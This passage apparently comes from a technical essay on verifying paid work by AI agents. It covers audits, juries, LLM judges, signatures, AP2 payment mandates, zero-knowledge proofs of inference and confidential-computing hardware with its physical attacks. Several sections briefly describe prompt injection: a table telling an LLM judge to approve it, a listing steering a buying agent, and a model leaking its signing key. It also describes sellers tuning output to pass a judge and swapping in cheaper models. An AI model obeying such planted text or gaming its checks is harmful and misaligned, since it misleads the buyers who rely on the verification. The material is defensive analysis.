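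Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of payments can make it stable for both sides always to be honest if the checker can only report pass or fail, honest work always passes, and checking costs something.

The buyer has a stronger reason to check than an outsider, since a bad table costs it $1,000. If the buyer also receives the deposit, checking pays whenever sellers cheat on more than 1.4% of jobs (20/1,400).

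The dilemma has also arisen in practice. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that miners, who added transactions to Ethereum at the time, could skip checking one another's work and spend the time earning rewards. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a July 2015 split in Bitcoin's ledger to the same incentive.

### Planted errors and random audits

Truebit plants errors so that checkers always have something to find. About once in every thousand tasks, the system requires the provider to submit a wrong result, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which tasks contain a planted error, so they have a reason to check them all.

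Funding the jackpot is expensive. If a check costs $20, the jackpot has to be at least $20,000 to cover a thousand checks. Truebit pays out no more than a third of its fund at once, so the fund would need at least $60,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost. For the contract job, which costs the seller $150, the low end would be an extra $750.

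A provider that knows its error is planted could also tip off a friend, or claim the jackpot under another name. Truebit requires deposits large enough to make this unprofitable. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping planted errors and asking each participant for evidence that it did the calculation itself. The evidence is a fingerprint that combines the intermediate results with the participant's own secret, so one participant can't use another's.

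Random audits are cheaper than repeating every job. At $20 per check, auditing 5% of jobs adds an average of $1 per job, whereas Yao and colleagues put the cost of always repeating the work at two to three times that of the original computing. But the seller has to post a larger deposit, which for the contract job is $2,800 at a 5% chance of detection.

Auditors can be lazy too. Yao and colleagues propose paying auditors a fee when they clear a provider, so an auditor that clears every provider without looking will usually get paid. Their scheme relies on most auditors being honest. Zhao and colleagues would pay checkers according to how their reports compare with one another, and would also plant marked items for them to find. Under this design, a checker that doesn't look can't expect to make money if the other checkers do look.

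### When the same model gives different answers

Repeating a job is a reliable check only if an honest repetition gives the same result, which is often not the case with language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Such a difference can lead the model to choose a different token, and all later tokens depend on that choice.

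GPUs don't do this at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, shows that a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found the same for whole models on Nvidia GPUs, apart from rare software functions. But the output generally changed when other requests were added to the batch, the group that the GPU processes together. The seller's table can therefore depend on what other requests the server was handling.

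Providers can fix the order of the additions, but this slows computation. *IsoMoE* (2026) reports that one serving system's repeatable mode cuts the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52%. *CoRun* (2026) found that fixing the order made matrix multiplication up to 36.2 times slower, depending on the size of the matrices.

Results also have to match across types of GPU, since the seller and the checker may use different ones. Arun and colleagues built software for this that adds 58% to the running time of a small Llama model on one high-end GPU, and 98% for a larger model on a version of that GPU with more memory. On an older GPU, the small model took more than three times as long with the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for the model's linear layers.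 *LLM-42* (2026) proposes avoiding much of the slowdown by generating text at full speed, then checking it and redoing any part that doesn't match.

The alternative is to accept small differences between results. Yao and colleagues measured how far honest results differ across four types of GPU and set a tolerance for each operator. They then tested attacks that altered intermediate results to change a model's answer while staying within the tolerances. None of these attacks succeeded, and no honest run triggered a dispute. With looser limits derived from rounding theory, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. Their settings slowed that model by only 0.3%, but new hardware or software may need new measurements before its owner can safely put money at stake.

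Karvonen and colleagues compare the output itself. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should pick the same token whenever the model chooses among likely ones. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When tokens didn't match, the checker measured how much higher a different token scored in its own calculation. Over 300 tokens, this score gap almost perfectly distinguished a full model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers, which is cheaper to run but can be less accurate. Smaller changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different GPUs.

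Such checks would be useful in today's market. Karvonen and colleagues report that on some services offering the model Kimi K2, the way it called other software was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. A configuration mistake could also cause this, so it doesn't prove that the services cheated.

All of these checks require somebody other than the seller to run the model. That is possible if the model's owner publishes its weights or gives a checker access, but not if the seller rents the model from a company that does neither. An agent's job may also depend on web pages that have changed since the agent did it. And two competent agents can summarise the same contract differently, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

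### Paying jurors to agree

When nobody can recompute the answer, people can vote on it. Kleros, a blockchain court, draws jurors at random from those who have staked its token. Each votes on the evidence, and jurors in the minority lose money to those in the majority. This is meant to lead honest jurors, who can't consult one another, to vote for the truth because they expect the others to.

The verifier's dilemma also affects juries. Suppose a juror earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. If juries clear the seller in 90% of disputes, a juror that always votes to clear without reading the evidence earns an average of $3.50 per dispute. A careful juror that always agrees with the majority earns $5, so reading the evidence is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.50.

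Bribery is a bigger problem. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack that can cost the briber nothing. A seller that has cheated promises $16 to every juror that votes to clear it, but only if the majority convicts. If the promise persuades most jurors to clear the seller, it owes them nothing.

| Juror's vote | If the majority clears the seller | If the majority convicts |
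|---|---|---|
| Convict | −$10 | +$5 |
| Clear, without the promise | +$5 | −$10 |
| Clear, with the promise | +$5 | +$6 |

With the promise, a juror earns more by voting to clear the seller, however the others vote. If all the jurors do so, the seller is cleared and owes them nothing. If the attack fails on a jury of 15, at most seven jurors voted to clear the seller, and it owes them at most $112. The seller would risk that to keep its $200 fee and $400 deposit.

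The attack depends on jurors caring only about money and believing the briber's promise, which a smart contract holding the $112 would make credible. Secret ballots help only if jurors can't prove how they voted, because a juror who wants the bribe will show the briber its vote. Appeals to larger juries raise both the amount the briber has to risk and the cost of an honest dispute.

A large token holder may be able to decide a case without bribing anyone. If jurors are drawn at random and every token has an equal chance of being drawn, someone with 30% of the staked tokens has a 22% chance of filling at least two seats on a jury of three. On a jury of 15, the chance of filling a majority of seats falls to 5%. This protection is absent where all token holders can vote, with one vote per token. If only a quarter of all tokens are used to vote, a voter with 15% of all tokens casts 60% of the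 votes.

UMA uses a token-weighted vote to settle disputed facts, including the outcomes of bets on the prediction market Polymarket. In March 2025, its voters settled a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They decided that it had, although the two governments had not signed a deal, and Polymarket let the result stand. The result of a vote that decides a payout can therefore differ from what many people would call the plain facts, though this case doesn't show that anybody bribed the voters.

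### Language models as judges

A human jury costs too much to judge a $200 table, but a language model can read the job description and the result instead, and compare a row with a contract in seconds. However, models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own, even though length and style don't determine whether a payment date is correct.

Even a fairly accurate judge can drive honest sellers away. Suppose a judge reviews every table and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. An honest seller with its $200 fee and $400 deposit at stake would lose an average of $60 per job to these errors, more than its $50 profit. The job is worth taking only if the error rate is below 8.3%.

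If three judges made mistakes independently and decided by majority vote, the 10% error rate would fall to 2.8% and the seller's average loss to about $17. If all three run on the same model, they may misread the same clause in the same way, leaving the error rate close to 10%. The seller could also test its tables on that model before delivery and keep adjusting them until they pass.

A model judge also has to read material that the seller supplies. A table could contain an instruction to approve it, and if the judge followed that instruction, the seller would control the decision about the deposit. These weaknesses are less serious if the model only flags suspicious rows for someone else to check.

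### A named arbiter

The contract job is small and its facts are in writing, so a single arbiter may be enough. Before work starts, the buyer and seller agree on the arbiter, and the buyer locks the $200 fee and the seller the $400 deposit in an escrow contract. Once the seller delivers the table, the buyer has an agreed time to object. If it doesn't, the seller gets the fee and its deposit back. If it does, the arbiter examines the complaint and decides whom the escrow contract pays.

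A post on Ethereum's developer forum describes this kind of escrow, which releases the money after a trusted third party or a group of voters approves, or after a cryptographic proof is verified. It also points out a flaw in an early design for ERC-8004's validation registry. The design identified work only by a fingerprint of the finished data, so a seller could get an easier job approved and use that approval to collect the fee for a harder one. The escrow contract therefore has to identify the task before the work is done.

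The agreement also has to define a fault clearly enough to leave little to argue about. If it says that each payment term in the table must match the signed contract, the buyer can object to one row, and the arbiter has to read only one contract. Requiring the table to be "useful" would invite a dispute over every job. Some contracts will still be ambiguous, for example about whether 30 days run from the invoice or the delivery, and the agreement could exclude those from penalties.

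To discourage false complaints, the buyer can put up a bond that it loses if the arbiter rejects its objection. Another forum post suggests using such a bond for public reports of misconduct. The accused agent can contest the report by posting its own bond, and the winner takes both. But an uncontested report becomes part of the agent's record, so a false report can still harm an honest agent that is offline and doesn't contest it.

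The arbiter has to earn more by ruling honestly than by taking a bribe. If it makes $50 per case and values $1 from its next case at 90 cents today, its future business is worth $450. The seller could save $600 with a false ruling, so it could offer a bribe of more than $450 and still come out ahead, and the arbiter would gain by accepting even if it were certain to lose all its clients. At $100 per case, the arbiter's future business is worth $900, which is more than the seller could profitably offer, but a competitor that gains $3,000 from disrupting the buyer could still bribe it.

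When disputes are smaller, an arbiter needs less future business at stake to resist a bribe. If the agents divide the work into ten $20 batches with a $40 deposit behind each, the seller can gain only $60 from a false ruling on one batch. An arbiter with $450 of future business has little reason to take a bribe that small, but its fee for a single case could easily exceed the value of the batch.

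## What can an agent prove about itself and its work with cryptography?

Arbiters, juries and challengers judge the contract seller's work after it delivers the table. With cryptography, the seller can send evidence with the table, and the buyer can check that evidence without asking anyone else. Each kind of evidence establishes one exact statement, which is often narrower than what the buyer wants to know.

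### Signatures and credentials

To sign messages, an agent keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. Changing one digit of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature on the table therefore shows that somebody with the seller's private key signed exactly that table, but not that the seller's owner wanted to send it. A compromised seller can sign false tables, and so can a thief who has copied the key.

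A signature also stays valid when somebody sends the same message again. In *Agent Identity Framework*, a draft circulated through the internet's main standards body, Sharif (2026) therefore wants agents to sign every operation separately, adding the time and a number that never repeats. In April 2026 he surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. By his count, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against repeated messages.

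A credential is a statement about an agent that a third party has signed. An auditor might test the seller on sample contracts and sign a file containing the result, an expiry date and the seller's public key. The buyer checks the auditor's signature, then asks the seller to sign a fresh random number to confirm that it holds the matching private key. These checks show that the auditor vouched for the seller, but not that the auditor tested it carefully.

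Credentials also go out of date. If one lasts 90 days and the seller's owner switches to a cheaper model on day 10, it stays valid for another 80 days unless the auditor notices and revokes it. Buyers then have to find out about the revocation. Sharif's version, an "agent passport", lets a buyer check the issuer's signature offline, but a buyer that stays offline can't learn of a recent revocation. Hu and Rong recommend short lifetimes, reliable revocation and more than one issuer. A one-day credential can be out of date for at most a day, as long as the auditor repeats the test before renewing it.

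### Payment mandates

The seller needs evidence about the buyer as well. If the buyer's company never agreed to spend $200, it may demand the money back.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. A user who is present sees the final order on a screen that no language model controls, and signs both. If the user is absent, the process has three steps:

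1. The user signs "open" mandates, which set limits such as a budget and contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds an offer, obtains an order signed by the merchant, and signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key.
3. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and compare the order with every limit that applies to it. They must use ordinary code for this, not a language model.

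The buyer's company could authorise one purchase of contract data extraction, for up to $200 and no later than 6 p.m. An order for $250 would fail the check, but one for $200 would pass, and the seller would know that the company had authorised it. The buyer would still learn nothing about the quality of the seller's work.

AP2's website advertises "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user", which is too strong for purchases made while the user is absent. The user signs only the limits, and the agent chooses what to buy within them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) points out that the signed mandates don't cover the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that influence this choice. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction in its listing that makes the agent choose that seller over a better one at the same price, and every check would still pass. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes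 the result as a valid transaction that doesn't match what the user wanted.

Under AP2, an agent should also wait for a rejection of one open mandate before presenting another, so that it can't approve several orders under the same authority. A compromised agent may ignore this rule, and merchants and payment companies would then have to notice the reuse themselves.

Mandates and their receipts can help an arbiter establish what the buyer ordered and what it agreed to pay, but not whether the table is correct. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure login standards, according to Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer. Mastercard has contributed a related system for recording what a user approved. Kaushik hopes common standards will prevent incompatible versions.

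### How a proof of inference works

Neither a signature nor a mandate shows which model the seller used. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that a provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model than it promised. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) can rule this out. It establishes that output y came from running input x through a model with particular weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Unlike re-running the job, the proof doesn't require a second party that has the weights.

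The seller first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. One common method splits the weights into blocks, computes a fingerprint of each block, then combines them in pairs until only one fingerprint remains. The seller can't change any weight afterwards without changing the final fingerprint. It can later reveal a single block, along with the fingerprints that connect it to the final one. With a million blocks, this takes 20 fingerprints. If the model's weights are public, the buyer can compute the final fingerprint itself and confirm which model it belongs to. If they are secret, the buyer can confirm only that the seller used the same weights each time.

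The seller's software then turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers. A multiplication becomes c = a × b. To prove that 23 divided by 8 rounds down to 2, the software supplies the remainder, 7. The equations require that 23 = 8 × 2 + 7 and that the remainder is between 0 and 7. A false answer of 1 would need a remainder of 15, which the equations don't allow.

These systems calculate modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 12 and 5 count as the same number, so a cheat could substitute one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of large language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits every intermediate value so that no such substitution can pass.

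Some functions are awkward to write as equations. One is softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. For such functions, the software lists every valid input-output pair in a table and proves that each pair it used appears there.

Checking every equation would take the buyer at least as long as running the model. But most of a language model's work consists of adding up products, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the sumcheck protocol verifies a huge sum in a few short rounds. The simplest case has two products. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4, so the correct total is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. One straight line, 3 + 2x, goes through the inputs at x = 0 and x = 1, and another, 2 + 2x, goes through the weights. Multiplying them gives

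4x² + 10x + 6,

which equals 6 at x = 0 and 20 at x = 1. The seller sends this formula, and the buyer checks that the two values add up to 26.

A seller that claims a total of 30 has to send a different formula, such as 8x² + 10x + 6. The buyer picks a random x, say 7. The false formula gives 468, while the two lines give 17 × 16 = 272, so the buyer rejects the claim. The buyer doesn't need the weights, because the seller can prove from its commitment that the weight line equals 16 at x = 7. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x, and Sable chooses x from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. With more products, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds.

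The two agents don't have to exchange messages for every round. The seller's software can instead derive each random number from a fingerprint of the proof so far, and the seller can't usefully control the result. The proof is then a single file, which the buyer's software checks against the input, the output and the fingerprint of the weights. In a zero-knowledge version, the seller's software also masks the values it reveals, so the buyer learns nothing about the weights.

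### What a proof costs

Proving takes far longer than running the model because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32.5 billion parameters, Sable makes about 108 billion table lookups. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that non-linear operations such as softmax often require most of the computation if the software has to express them as equations rather than use tables. It also estimates that general-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to a million times as long as the original calculation.

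Larger models require more arithmetic and memory. Longer texts take disproportionately more work, because a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens together, but 398 seconds to prove a single text of the same total length.

Systems that specialise in language models have reduced the cost considerably. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg and Xia and colleagues give these figures for newer systems:

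| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.12 billion parameters | 22 seconds per run | – | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | 86 tokens per minute | – | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | Yes |

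The first two systems ran on ordinary processors and the others on a single high-end GPU, so their speeds are not directly comparable. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's FlashProve takes about 72 times as long per GPU as a fast server does to read the same text. On 4,096 tokens, Sable takes about 50 times as long as its own software does to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard setup.

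The systems also prove different statements. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof normally covers only the token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and it still passes a reply that the seller has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the point where it ends. If the model picks its tokens at random, Sable also fixes the source of the randomness, so the seller can't keep rerunning the model until it gets an answer it likes.

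Sable doesn't hide everything about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. It also proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. On a standard test text, this version and the original gave the same most likely next token 86% of the time. On an exam covering many subjects, the whole-number version scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

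Other systems try to save time by dividing the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once, and links the layers through fingerprints of the values that pass between them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the layers. It has been run on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only once.

### The contract job with a proof

Suppose the buyer's batch contains 100 contracts, and each contract and its answer together come to about 4,000 tokens. If the seller uses Sable and proves four contracts at a time, the proofs cost about $4.40 in GPU time and take an hour and 45 minutes on one GPU. The buyer has to download about 6 GB and spend 11 minutes checking the proofs on one processor core. The proofs are affordable for a $200 job but not for a $5 one.

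If every proof passes, the buyer knows that the promised model produced each answer from the contract it was given. The buyer's software has to compare the input in each proof with the buyer's files, because a seller could otherwise prove that it ran the right model on the wrong contracts. If the seller's code combines the answers into a table, the buyer also has to check the table against them.

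The proof's value depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the buyer's own tests suggest that the promised model gets 90% of such tables right. Since the seller can't have used a cheaper model, the buyer can take p to be 0.9 and expect to gain $80, even if the seller has no record. If the model gets only 75% of tables right, the proof still passes, but the buyer should expect to lose $100.

Like a win in a challenge game, a valid proof doesn't mean that the model read the contracts correctly. It also doesn't protect against prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in one contract makes the model report false payment terms, the seller can still prove that the model produced that answer. The weights could also contain a hidden weakness from training, and the fingerprint would still correctly identify the faulty model.

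The seller could separately prove how well its model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a model with committed weights, using inputs that an auditor chooses. If the auditor picks sample contracts only after the seller has committed, the seller can't prepare a special model for the test. The paper estimates that auditing a 13-billion-parameter model on one 512-token input takes 131 seconds, based on adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data. Good results on sample contracts would raise the buyer's estimate of p, but they wouldn't guarantee that the next table is correct.

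### Results that anyone can check

For some jobs, the buyer can check the result directly and doesn't need to know which model or agent produced it. The clearest case is a formal mathematical proof, which spells out every step so that a program can check it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents a large example. According to SiliconANGLE, several dozen agents wrote 6 billion tokens in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, to whom Anthropic sent the proof, said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a dishonest or compromised one could not get a false step past the checker. People still have to check that the theorem and its definitions express what mathematicians mean by them.

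Software can be checked in the same way if its specification is complete. Suppose a buyer orders a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes using AI systems to prove that real cryptographic software meets formal specifications.

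A program can check only part of the contract job, because somebody has to interpret the contracts. The buyer could require the seller to quote the sentence behind each payment term and give its page number. A simple text search then confirms that the sentence is there. To pass this check, a dishonest seller would have to find a plausible sentence in every contract, which is a large part of the honest work. The search can't determine whether an amendment on a later page changes the term, so the buyer would still need to check a few contracts more carefully.

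### Proving good behaviour

Hu and Rong object that proofs do not directly solve the problem of an agent with the wrong goals. An agent can carry out every calculation correctly while working against its client. For example, a seller could prove that it ran the promised model on the buyer's contracts and also sell copies of those contracts to a competitor. The proof would not rule out the sale, because it covers only the calculation.

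One reply is that the parties can choose a statement about behaviour instead, as AP2 does with spending limits. Anyone who defines a new kind of limit must include a procedure for evaluating it, so a merchant can check an order without knowing the agent's motives. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a developer can prove that during training it limited the influence of each person's data and added the promised noise, which helps protect privacy.

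This reply works for rules that a program can evaluate, such as "never pay more than $200", but not for rules like "choose the seller that is best for the company". The check also has to come before the action takes effect, as it does when a merchant refuses an order that exceeds the budget. A proof that arrives after the buyer's money has gone can only help the buyer get it back. When both conditions hold, the agent's intentions matter less, because even a hostile agent can't complete an action that fails the check.

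### Software bugs and stolen keys

Solberg calculates that a false Sable proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing on each attempt. The calculation assumes an ideal fingerprint function and includes the effect of the extra computing work required of a cheat. A mistake in the design or code is therefore a much more realistic danger than a lucky guess. For example, a missing limit on one intermediate value could let a seller change the model's answer and still produce a valid proof.

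Developers can use formal proofs to find such mistakes. Solberg reports that Anthropic did this for the FlashProve protocol but only tested the programs that carry it out. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) goes further for another proof system by connecting the mathematical guarantee to a verifier that can run. It also mentions a similar project that had left a supporting step unproved in the version it examined. Solberg tested Sable on a small model by altering every message in a proof, one at a time, and requiring the verifier to reject each altered proof. Such tests catch many errors but can't rule out all of them.

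Signatures and mandates also depend on keeping private keys secret. If a language model can read its agent's key, a prompt injection might cause it to reveal the key, and the attacker could then sign messages from anywhere until the issuer revokes the credential and other agents learn of the revocation. It is safer to keep the key in a separate program that signs only orders within fixed limits. An attacker who takes over the model can still request signatures, but can't steal the key or exceed the limits.

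## Can secure hardware and spot checks replace a full proof?

Proving the model's output for the contract job with Sable costs about $4.40 and takes an hour and 45 minutes on one GPU. The seller can instead run its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can sign a statement about the program inside it. A checker can also test whether the output matches the promised model, or recheck a random sample of jobs. These methods are cheaper, but each relies on assumptions that a proof doesn't need.

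### How remote attestation works

Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. In each case the processor encrypts the isolated software's memory to keep the machine's owner out. Remote attestation lets the buyer check which software started there:

1. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
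2. The buyer sends a random number. The TEE prepares a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key that the software has just created.
3. The hardware signs the report with a secret key. The buyer follows a chain of signatures from that key to the manufacturer.
4. The buyer compares the measurement with the value it expects. It can compute this value by building the software from published source code, or get it from an auditor.
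5. If everything matches, the buyer encrypts the contracts with the public key, which is meant to let only the software in the TEE read them.

Most language models also need a GPU, which issues its own attestation report. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode releases its encryption keys only after the chain of attestations passes.

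The measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start. If the software fetches the model's weights later, it has to check their fingerprint itself, and the buyer has to confirm from the code that it does. If the software sends the contracts to a model run by another company, the attestation doesn't identify that model.

One advantage of attestation over a zero-knowledge proof is that a working TEE keeps the contracts hidden from the seller's owner. The seller's software must read the contracts to produce a zero-knowledge proof, and the proof doesn't stop the owner from reading them too.

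### The cost of a confidential GPU

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. The server had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX.

| Workload | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well configured | under 1% |
| Four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
| Serving software with unsuitable settings | 30–40% |
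| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The calculations hardly slow down. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. Sending the GPU a single task takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test with 181 tasks per step, sending them one by one made each step take 2.4 times as long, while bundling them made it only 4% longer.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software, so independent measurements would be useful. They didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, or test whether the protection works. Older GPUs protect less. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts its traffic to and from the CPU, but not its own memory or the direct links between GPUs.

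Running the model for the contract job costs 5 to 9 cents in GPU time, judging by Sable's figures. A 3% slowdown adds a fraction of a cent.

### What the buyer has to trust

The chain of signatures begins with the manufacturer, so the buyer trusts Intel, AMD or Nvidia to have designed the hardware correctly and to guard its keys. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a way to attest properties of large models, assumes that Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100 work as described. In a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual suspects that Intel and AMD keep root keys for every processor they ship, which a government could demand, though he calls this speculative.

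The buyer also relies on firmware, the low-level software that sets up the hardware. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED* that someone who controls a server's software could read and change memory that SEV-SNP protects, and forge attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access and worked every time, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* in Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates that address it. Attestation reports include firmware version numbers, so the buyer can refuse a machine without the update.

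Those version numbers are only as reliable as the key used to sign them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that secret could make a machine with old firmware pass as an updated one.

Even a genuine report doesn't show that the measured program is safe. The buyer, or somebody it trusts, has to read the code, which isn't always possible. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the boot firmware of its confidential virtual machines but not the source code, so customers can confirm which file is running but can't easily see what it does.

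The report also has to be fresh, because without the random number in step 2, the seller could reuse a report from before it replaced the program. Even with a fresh report, the buyer can be caught in a diversion attack, where it verifies a legitimate server but sends its data to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The weakness affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp data privately, among others.

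### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

The hardest assumption to defend is that no attacker has physical control of the server. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Affected products | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
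| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | under $1,000 | Attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel, secrecy on Intel and AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Integrity of protected memory, and attestation on TDX |

Battering RAM, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, requires limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff would have. According to the Ritual engineer, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Both of these attacks gave the researchers a genuine signing key, which they could use to forge attestations that passed the standard checks.

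*TEE.fail* matters most for a buyer that wants to know which model ran. In it, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted Intel attestation keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They then used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without TEE protection. One application they attacked was an interface to a language model.

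In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed only one short visit to install their device. An attacker who also controls the server's software can do the rest remotely. On TDX, they made their own virtual machine pass attestation as somebody else's trusted one, in both the default mode and the stronger one. They could also read another customer's protected memory, but they showed this only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

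Intel and AMD don't plan to stop these attacks on existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, as Intel had already said of WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* give the same reason for planning no fix against TEE.fail or Battering RAM. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through an update.

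This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose operator has nothing to gain from cheating. It does not help the buyer if the seller's owner keeps the server in an office. The seller saves $150 each time it invents a table instead of doing the work, so $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after seven jobs, not counting the owner's time and skill. The owner could also sell forged attestations to other dishonest sellers.

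### Finding out where the machine is

One remedy is for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The buyer then checks this statement together with the attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes such endorsements because, it argues, there is no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix as of 2026. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also tries to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre.

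When the Ritual engineer compared the large cloud companies, Microsoft's attestation showed that a machine was in Microsoft's cloud. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had no signature showing they were in Google's, so he could have run Google's firmware in his basement and produced an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a solution. Intel had published a standard format for operators' endorsements, but the tools weren't available yet.

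An endorsement protects the buyer from a seller that rents its server and cannot open it. The buyer then has to trust the cloud operator, which can open it. To guard against one dishonest operator, the buyer could order the same computation from sellers in two clouds and compare the results. The comparison makes a false result easier to notice, but using a second cloud also gives a second operator a chance to read the contracts.

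### Testing the model by its output

Checks on the output need no special hardware. They help sellers as well as buyers, since a seller that rents its model may get a cheaper one than it pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies what an auditor can learn by sending questions to a model and reading the answers. The provider might use a compressed version of the model, substitute another model for only some requests, recognise the auditor's questions, or limit the information it returns.

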